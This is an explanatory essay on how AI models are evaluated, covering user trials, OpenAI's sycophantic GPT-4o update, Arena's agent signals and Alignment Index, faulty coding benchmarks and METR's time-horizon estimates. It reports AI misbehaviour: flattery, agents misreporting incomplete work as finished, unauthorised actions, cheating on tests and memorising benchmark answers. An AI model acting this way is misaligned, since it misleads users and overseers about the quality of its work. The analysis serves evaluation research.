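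Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had GPT-4o play the patients.

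| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People using their normal sources | roughly 45% | about the same as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies the figure of roughly 45%. The groups did not differ significantly in the level of care they chose. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the models may have slightly helped or harmed people's decisions, but a large benefit is unlikely.

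Two problems kept some of the models' knowledge out of people's answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and in only seven of those did the person add more symptoms later.

Many people then failed to use a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can mean bleeding around the brain, but only one said that the headache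 came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on a standard medical test would not have predicted this, because they were largely unrelated to how well users did. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%, but in several cases they scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right.

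The simulated patients did better than real people and varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none. They also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing care on one scenario than another, people using GPT-4o did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. A developer who relied on simulated patients would have misjudged both how well people did and where they needed help.

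People who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. The illnesses were imagined, so nobody got better or worse afterwards, and participants had no way to find out that the chatbot hadn't helped.

Someone with real chest pain would probably describe it more carefully than a participant paid £2.25 for the whole study. Naming a condition also matters less than going to the right place, and the groups did about equally well at choosing where to go. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results for users, and only another trial with people could settle that.

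### Practice scores and exam scores

An assistant can also improve someone's work while they use it but leave them less able to do that work alone. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another could use a tutoring version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, and a third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

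The students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with no AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice than those with no AI and about the same in the exam. The exam results suggest that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning and the tutoring version made little difference to it, although both would have looked very successful from the practice scores alone.

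Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. The exam came soon after the practice, so the trial doesn't show how much either group remembered months later. The trial used GPT-4, which has long been superseded, but a better model could reduce learning further, since a student who can rely on every answer being correct has even less reason to work problems out alone.

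### Advice that people follow

Researchers can test personal advice, which has no exam, by asking people later what they did and how they feel. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

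By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done so.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, by 0.09 points (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.15), perhaps because talking about a hobby is more pleasant. At the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, and the interval included zero. Measuring only on the first day would have suggested that discussing problems with a chatbot was bad for people.

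People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, and they rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better. The same was true in the control group, who got advice about their hobbies, and the gap in ratings was almost exactly the same. Without that group, the difference would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

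Everyone in the trial, including the control group, talked to GPT-4o, so Luettgau and colleagues could not tell whether people would have done better or worse with a friend's advice or no advice. They also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice. Overall well-being is hard to change with one 20-minute conversation. The advice could have helped someone get through a job interview without changing how satisfied she was with her life three weeks later.

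Safety was harder to judge because a filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message. The trial therefore tested a somewhat safer chatbot than GPT-4o alone. Its participants also mostly had everyday problems.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, looked at personalisation over five days. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, and a third's had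 neither. The results cover the 992 people who finished all five days.

Personalisation made little difference to how participants saw the chatbot. All three groups felt closer to it with every session and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Personalisation also did not lead people to accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a test on the last day.

In the first session, participants were less inclined to take advice from either personalised chatbot. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information about them yet, so its different instructions may have caused this, rather than a dislike of chatbots that know too much about their users.

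Participants' reports also differed from their behaviour. Those in the memory group described their conversations as no more intimate than other participants did, but the number of pieces of personal information in their messages rose faster over the week than in the group without personalisation. This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, a questionnaire alone would miss an effect on privacy.

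By the end of the study, participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking other people for advice than they had at the start. The questionnaire group did not show this decline. Compared with the group without personalisation, its members were more comfortable asking experts, a statistically significant difference, and the difference for asking friends was just short of significant.

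Akbulut and colleagues attribute many of the changes to repeated use of the chatbot. Their random assignment supports conclusions about personalisation, but every group used a chatbot, so the study can't isolate the effects of repeated use. Even without a chatbot, people might have become less comfortable asking friends for advice after five days of thinking about difficult relationships. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which measured satisfaction with other people, included a group without a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also stopped measuring on the fifth day and did not record whether anyone's relationships improved.

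### What trials cost

Payments to participants varied widely, mainly because some trials took much more of their time. The totals below are estimates from the published rates and leave out researchers' salaries and the cost of running the models.

| Trial | Participants | Approximate payments | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 243 | $3,600 | Seven assistants, no assistant |
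| Becker and colleagues | 16 | $74,000 | AI allowed, AI not allowed |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | £2,900 | Three models, people's normal sources |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | $60,000 | Two kinds of personalisation, none |

The medical trial cost little per answer. Researchers would need about 2,100 answers per model to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models in how often people choose the right care. At the same rate of pay, testing ten models would cost about £24,000. Writing good cases and getting doctors to agree on them is harder than paying for the answers, and ten scenarios cover only a small part of what people ask about their health.

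Becker and colleagues' trial was expensive because experienced developers spent nearly 500 hours on real work. It gave a realistic picture of one kind of programming, but with only 16 participants, its margin of error was wide. The same money could have paid for a trial of many more students doing short exercises, which would have revealed less about professional work.

Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, but their paper came out 16 months later, when developers had moved on to newer models. Someone choosing a model today could reuse the study's scenarios and methods, but not its scores. Companies with many users can get results sooner by randomly assigning those users to different versions of a model.

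## Measuring results in live use

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product, leaves the others with the current one and compares the two groups. The company can compare only what the product records, mostly clicks, messages and return visits. A new version can increase all of these while giving people worse help.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first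 account of the episode.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update had gone through:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the update |
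| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

The hands-on testers worried mostly about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured it either, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the good metrics despite a few testers' unease.

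The A/B test may well have measured preference accurately, since users probably did like the new version more. Usage patterns would not necessarily have revealed the problem either, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were also more eager to return to a sycophantic chatbot.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward when training the update. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should earn more of them in an A/B test, so the test gave little independent evidence that the model had become more helpful.

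After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes to the model.

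The sycophancy tests are the most clearly useful of these changes, because they measure the fault directly. It's harder to know how much weight a tester's unease deserves, because OpenAI's account does not give the number of earlier updates that also felt slightly off to someone but turned out well.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change should help when users eventually discover that an answer was bad, as the shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' experiment. It may not help with flattery, since participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks came to see it as a source of advice closer to friends and family.

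### Five signals from people at work

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models on jobs people bring to its site. Users don't have to compare two answers. They give each job to an agent that can run commands, edit files and search the web. In one week, the site recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the most common, at 17.5%, followed by looking things up, planning, and work with images or video. The longer projects included an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a website listing sports broadcasts.

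Arena picks the model for each session at random, so every model gets a similar mix of easy and hard jobs, and of patient and impatient users.

Arena then looks for signals, meaning events in the session that may indicate how well the agent did. It began with five:

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
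| Praise versus complaint | Success if the user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake after a correction |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails through its own fault, with a penalty for giving up |
| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that does not exist |

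Bash is a program that carries out typed commands. The last two signals come from the computer's responses, so an agent cannot improve them by charming the user. The other three depend on how the user reacts.

### From sessions to a score

Arena calculates a treatment effect for each model on each signal. This is the average result with that model minus the average result for a reference mix, in which every model normally gets an equal share of sessions. In outline, the estimate for model t is

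Effect of t = (Σ w_i·Y_i / Σ w_i, over sessions with t) − (Σ w_i·Y_i / Σ w_i, over all sessions)

Here Y_i is the result of session i, for example 1 for an approval and 0 for a disapproval. The weight w_i is the chance of drawing that session's model in the reference mix, divided by its actual chance when the session began. The weight corrects for some models appearing more often than others.

Take three models with success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and 1,000 sessions in which model A is twice as likely to appear as either of the others:

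| Model | Sessions | Successes | Weight of each session | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | (1/3) / 0.50 = 0.67 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| B | 250 | 125 | (1/3) / 0.25 = 1.33 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| C | 250 | 100 | (1/3) / 0.25 = 1.33 | 40 − 50 = −10 |

Without weights, the overall success rate would be 525 out of 1,000, or 52.5%, and model B would appear to reduce success by 2.5 points. Weighting makes each model contribute equally to the average, which becomes 50%.

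The effects depend on which other models are in the pool. If a fourth model with a 10% success rate joined, the average would fall to 40% and A's effect would rise to +20, although A had not changed. The gaps between A, B and C would stay the same, so they are safer to compare than the effects. Arena gives recent sessions more weight so the ranking stays current as new models arrive.

Finally, Arena averages the effects on the five signals. According to Arena, GPT 5.5 at its "High" setting led in June with a "net improvement" of 10.7%, and Grok 4.3 was last with −25.1%. Confirmed success made up only a fifth of the score, so GPT 5.5 did not necessarily complete 10.7% more jobs than the average model.

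The average also weights every signal equally. A model that gains 10 points on confirmed success and nothing elsewhere scores +2, while one that gains 15 points by avoiding calls to nonexistent tools and nothing elsewhere scores +3. The second model would rank higher, even though users approved its work less often. Most users would surely accept a few failed tool calls, which they may never notice, in return for more finished jobs.

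### Why Arena changed the signals

Two of the original signals had a flaw that random assignment could not fix. Steerability counted only turns that followed a correction, and bash recovery counted only sessions in which a command had failed. The model affects how often corrections and failed commands occur. Even if two models receive equally hard jobs, the jobs on which they make mistakes may differ greatly in difficulty.

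Suppose two agents each do 100 jobs. The careless one needs correcting on 40 and fixes 30 of those mistakes, so its steerability is 75%. The careful one needs correcting on only the ten hardest jobs and fixes six, so its steerability is 60%. The careless agent scores higher but leaves ten users with an unsolved problem, compared with four for the careful one.

Arena acknowledged this on 30 September 2026, when it changed steerability to assess every agent turn it could judge. An agent now gets credit for needing no correction, and repeated corrections count against it more than a single correction it acts on immediately. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which measures failures per command and so rewards a session with no failures.

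Arena also changed how it detects failures for the new bash signal. The old rules sometimes treated a search that correctly found nothing as an error. They also missed errors when the agent passed one command's output to another, because bash then normally reports only whether the last command succeeded. An LLM judge now assesses each command's purpose, its result and the cause of any error. This should be more accurate, but the judge's mistakes now affect the signal. Counting failures per command could also favour an agent that runs many trivial commands. Two failures in 40 commands give a failure rate of 5%, compared with 20% for two in ten, although the user faced the same number of errors.

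On 18 November, Arena announced a wider revision, with updated signal definitions and a new Agent Arena Index. The leaderboard now gives scores in points instead of a percentage improvement over the average model, and has separate rankings for knowledge work, coding, chat and alignment. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. It shows four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer includes calls to nonexistent tools.

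Claude Fable 5.2 leads that index with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1,346 points, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334. Fable 5.2's overall lead must therefore come from the other signals, and someone who cares only about task completion has little reason to prefer it to either of the other two models.

That person has a good reason not to choose Fable 5.2, because a typical task with it costs $33.11 and takes an hour, compared with $8.60 and about 26 minutes with Opus 5.5. All three models ran at their maximum setting. Arena added the cost of each task to the leaderboard in August. Live use is a good place to measure cost, because a model with a low list price can still be expensive if it takes more steps or if users need more attempts to get what they want. Neither the ranking nor the cost of a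 session accounts for the time the user spends checking the result.

The new scores look like those on Arena's chat leaderboard, but Agent Arena began without pairwise votes, so its points may not mean the same thing. Comparing a model's ranks in June and November is also risky, because a change may come from the revised definitions rather than the model. Arena has promised to publish older scores recalculated under the new rules for the two signals it revised in the autumn.

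### When the user's reaction misleads

Even with better definitions, these measurements still depend on users' opinions. An approval click comes after the user has seen the agent work, so it is better informed than a vote on two short replies. But it is still one person's judgement of work they may not be able to check. In their opening message, 45% of users asked for a finished product and another 14% let the agent work on its own, according to Arena. These users may see only a summary and a file that opens.

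Many users never press either button, and Arena's June post does not report what share of users pressed one. Random assignment makes the sessions comparable at the start, but it doesn't ensure that users of different models are equally likely to leave a rating. Suppose two agents each succeed in 600 of 1,000 sessions. Users of the first rate 20% of successes and 20% of failures, which gives 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals, or a measured success rate of 60%. Users of the second also rate 20% of successes but only 10% of failures, because more of them close the page without rating when the agent fails. This gives 120 approvals and 40 disapprovals, or a measured success rate of 75%, even though both agents succeeded equally often.

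Praise and complaints have the same problem, because only some people write "looks great" or complain. Using praise as a measure may also reward flattery, as the thumbs-up ratings did for GPT-4o.

Steerability can reward giving in to a user who is wrong. If a user wrongly insists that an agent misread a spreadsheet, changing the figures will probably satisfy him, while standing by them may bring another complaint. Agents seem to resist seldom. In Arena's own data, they sounded firm after 26% of corrections but declined to make the change after only 2.7% and argued that the user was wrong after 1.4%, though users are probably mistaken more often than that.

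### Comparing an agent's claims with its actions

A record of the session can show faults that the user missed. In June, Arena looked at requests with several parts and found that agents completed every part in 58% of cases and left one unfinished in 34%. In the other 8%, the agent dropped a part without telling the user. Arena calls presenting incomplete work as complete "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice it may well click "approve".

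On 8 October, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It measures three kinds of failure:

- An unauthorised action is something the user did not ask for or allow, such as deleting files.
- False attribution means giving the wrong source for a statement or fact.
- Deceptive completion means claiming to have finished work that the agent has not done, including checks it never performed.

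Arena's fact-checking by web search cannot catch the last of these, but the evidence is in the session itself, where Agent Mode records the agent's commands and the computer's responses. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, an evaluator can look for three things in the record:

1. Did the agent run the tests? If there is no such command, the claim is false.
2. Did they pass? The output may show errors that the agent left out of its summary.
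3. Were they still the same tests? An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it, so the evaluator also has to check which files it edited.

The same method would expose the assistant that hides failed backups, if the error appeared in the record. It can't verify claims that leave no evidence in the record, such as having read a long contract "carefully". It also depends on correctly matching each sentence to the commands it describes. A judge that takes "I checked the code" to mean "I ran the tests" would wrongly label an honest agent as lying.

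Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that alignment had improved from one generation to the next. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking and Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to IT之家's report on Arena's latest funding round, *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*. Arena therefore seems to have named the best model from each of three companies, not the top three overall. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Opus 5.5 came first by a wide margin and Grok did badly on CheatBench, a separate test of how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts. A buyer would therefore need to decide which kind of misconduct matters more.

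Small differences on the index may also be due to chance. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A model that made false claims in 1% of its sessions would have about 33 cases, with a margin of error of roughly a third of a percentage point, so it would be hard to distinguish from a model with a rate of 1.3%. Serious failures, such as deleting a user's files, are presumably rarer still and can have little effect on an average.

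Arena also does business with companies it ranks. In its January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with and said it earned its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. These ties make it more important that outsiders can check how Arena classified each session, although they do not show that its rankings are biased.

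### After the download

Even an accurate record of a session doesn't show what happens after the session ends. In the week that Arena described in June, users downloaded more than 50,000 files and folders. A download suggests that the user thought the work was worth keeping, but it doesn't show whether she opened the file again, spent three hours repairing it or sent it to a client who found a mistake. The user may approve a backup script that runs without errors but fails months later when she needs her files.

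Researchers deal with this by contacting trial participants again, as Luettgau and colleagues did after two to three weeks. A company could later ask a random sample of its users what they did with the work, though some would not reply. Those who had a bad experience might be the least likely to answer, which would recreate the problem with the approval buttons.

Arena could measure some later results without a questionnaire. Since August, users have been able to connect Agent Mode to their projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, so that the agent can propose changes there. In October, Arena added connections to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Vercel, which hosts websites. With users' permission, Arena could check whether a project accepted the agent's code and whether someone had to undo it a month later. Because Arena had picked the model at random, it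 could attribute a difference in those results to the model, as long as it could follow up nearly all the sessions, including those in which the user gave up.

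## Where outcome measures fail and where preference is the right measure

Programmers often use automated tests to decide whether new code is good enough, and so do coding benchmarks for models. A model's confident tone can't change the result, but the test can be wrong, and a model can sometimes pass it without doing the job. Even when the model does the job, passing the test is only a step towards something the user wants, and somebody has to decide what that is.

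### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers per problem, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

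Many faulty tests survived this selection. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never named, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

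About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score above 84%, however skilled it was. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had been trained on answers to problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from later versions of the software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro.

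OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In separate reviews, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a team of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

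These faults can raise scores as well as lower them. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70% from those alone. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes, and the engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A model might pass others by guessing what the tests require or by remembering the original fix. A score of 80.3% therefore doesn't mean the model solved 80.3% of the tasks properly.

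Neither audit used a random sample. The first covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it tended to find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. The second reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the unflagged tasks may include more broken ones.

Still, anyone can rerun a suspicious test, show that it rejects correct code, and remove it. Finding the bad votes among several million is much harder, because a vote usually comes without a reason.

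### Three estimates for one model

METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out, instead of solving the problem.

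| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval in the second row extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

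Which row to use depends on the question. For a customer who orders software, a cheat is a failure because it gives her nothing usable. A safety researcher wants to know what the model could do, and a cheat doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. For the researcher, 11.3 hours may be too low, but 270 hours credits the model with work it never did. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure also depends on detecting it, since any cheating that METR missed would count as success.

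METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone.

People who want a particular model to win can also rig a public vote. In an automated test, the model being tested can manipulate the result itself, and this risk grows as models get better at finding faults in software.

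### More code, few more users

Even if the tests are sound and the model passes them legitimately, the code still has to become something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request submits changes for review, and a release is a version packaged for users.

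| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The last figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Without them, commits still rose by about 145%, so their exclusion explains only a small part of the gap.

The number of new apps also grew faster than their use. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's store between 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are poor or whether people haven't found them yet. Their data exclude software that companies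 write for themselves, which may account for some of the missing benefit.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish the code. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. When they fitted this model to the autocomplete results, it came out roughly as

Output = (0.75 × x^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is the output of the previous stage compared with its old level, and human effort stays the same. If x doubles, output rises by 43%. However large x becomes, output never rises by more than 59%. Applied five times, from lines of code to releases, the formula turns autocomplete's 228% increase in code into a 9% increase in releases. The measured increase was 10%, though the researchers chose the two constants to fit these same results.

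Nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the 180%.

Commit counts could easily mislead a company choosing a coding assistant. Developers who adopted OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits when working alongside it, and those who adopted GitHub's own agent made 43% more. But neither group published detectably more releases. Codex looks much better when judged by commits, while releases don't distinguish the two agents.

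### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Medical researchers have long had this problem. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take years, so they would rather measure whether tumours shrink. They call an early measure used in this way a surrogate endpoint. Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict rule for when this is legitimate. Researchers usually test it as four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, sets out for a drug. With a choice of language model in place of the drug, they are:

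1. The choice of model affects the late result.
2. The choice of model affects the early measure.
3. The early measure and the late result are correlated.
4. Among cases with the same early measure, the late result no longer depends on the model.

The fourth is the most demanding. In symbols, it requires that

P(late result | early measure, model) = P(late result | early measure)

A measure can correlate with success and still compare assistants wrongly, as the backup example shows. The frank and concealing assistants each set up backups for 100 users, and each succeeds 60 times. The frank one produces 60 clean logs and 40 error messages, while the concealing one produces 100 clean logs. Across both assistants, 75% of the clean logs and none of the error messages come from working backups, so a clean log predicts success quite well. Yet counting clean logs puts the concealing assistant ahead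 by 100 to 60, because it also produces clean logs for its 40 failed backups.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good early measure for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease in another way. Tumour size fails as a surrogate if one of the treatments can have fatal side effects.

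The same reasoning applies to language models. In τ-bench, the shop's database is a good stand-in for whether Mei Davis would get her $54.04, because a real shop would pay the refund whichever agent had recorded the return. But it is a poor way to predict whether she would shop there again, since a rude agent could drive her away without changing the record. Similarly, hidden tests may be a fair way to compare two coding models until a third model cheats on them. Evaluators therefore need to recheck an early measure when models start behaving differently.

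Proving that a surrogate works is difficult. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial often has too few participants to test the fourth condition. A small trial that finds no remaining effect of the treatment may have missed one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

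Medical statisticians therefore combine data from many trials and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the early measure also have a larger effect on the late one. Evaluators could do this with pairs of models, but they would need trials that record both measures, and few exist. The early measure failed badly in one of them, the Turkish mathematics trial, where the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

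### What a benchmark claims to measure

A benchmark can also fail because it has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well their creators had addressed construct validity.

Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Statistical tests or margins of error were used to compare models in 16.0% of the papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

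A test can mislead even when it contains no errors. The review gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions use numbers that are easy to work with because students can't use calculators. A model could do well on these questions and still struggle with larger numbers. Its score would then overstate its general mathematical ability, even though it accurately measured performance on the competition questions.

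*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check that evaluators can make without waiting for real-world results. If several benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. This check can expose a benchmark that measures something else, but it can't show that any of them predicts whether a model will help an engineer, because their problems may all use the same easy numbers.

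The review covers papers published up to 2024, so it omits newer tests of complete jobs. It also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the newer tests need the same scrutiny, because "economically valuable work" is at least as hard to define as "reasoning", and the final balance in a vending simulation measures business skill only to the extent that the simulation resembles a business.

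### Who chooses the objective

The mathematics trial used an exam as its outcome because the researchers assumed that students were there to learn. A student who only wanted to finish her homework might have called the ordinary chatbot a success. Auditing the exam could not settle this disagreement, which is about whether the chatbot should help students learn or help them finish their homework.

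*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. Much of the paper also applies to evaluation.

One of its arguments is that preferences don't capture the content of people's values. A choice of A over B doesn't record whether A was kinder, more honest or just funnier.

Some values also have no common scale. Someone who shows a chatbot her poem may want both honesty and encouragement, with no fixed idea of how much of one she would give up for the other. If she has to vote, she will pick a response, and the Bradley–Terry model will treat her choice as evidence of a single underlying strength.

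The paper also points out that the standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. A customer may prefer an agent that grants refunds against the shop's rules, but other people would pay for those refunds.

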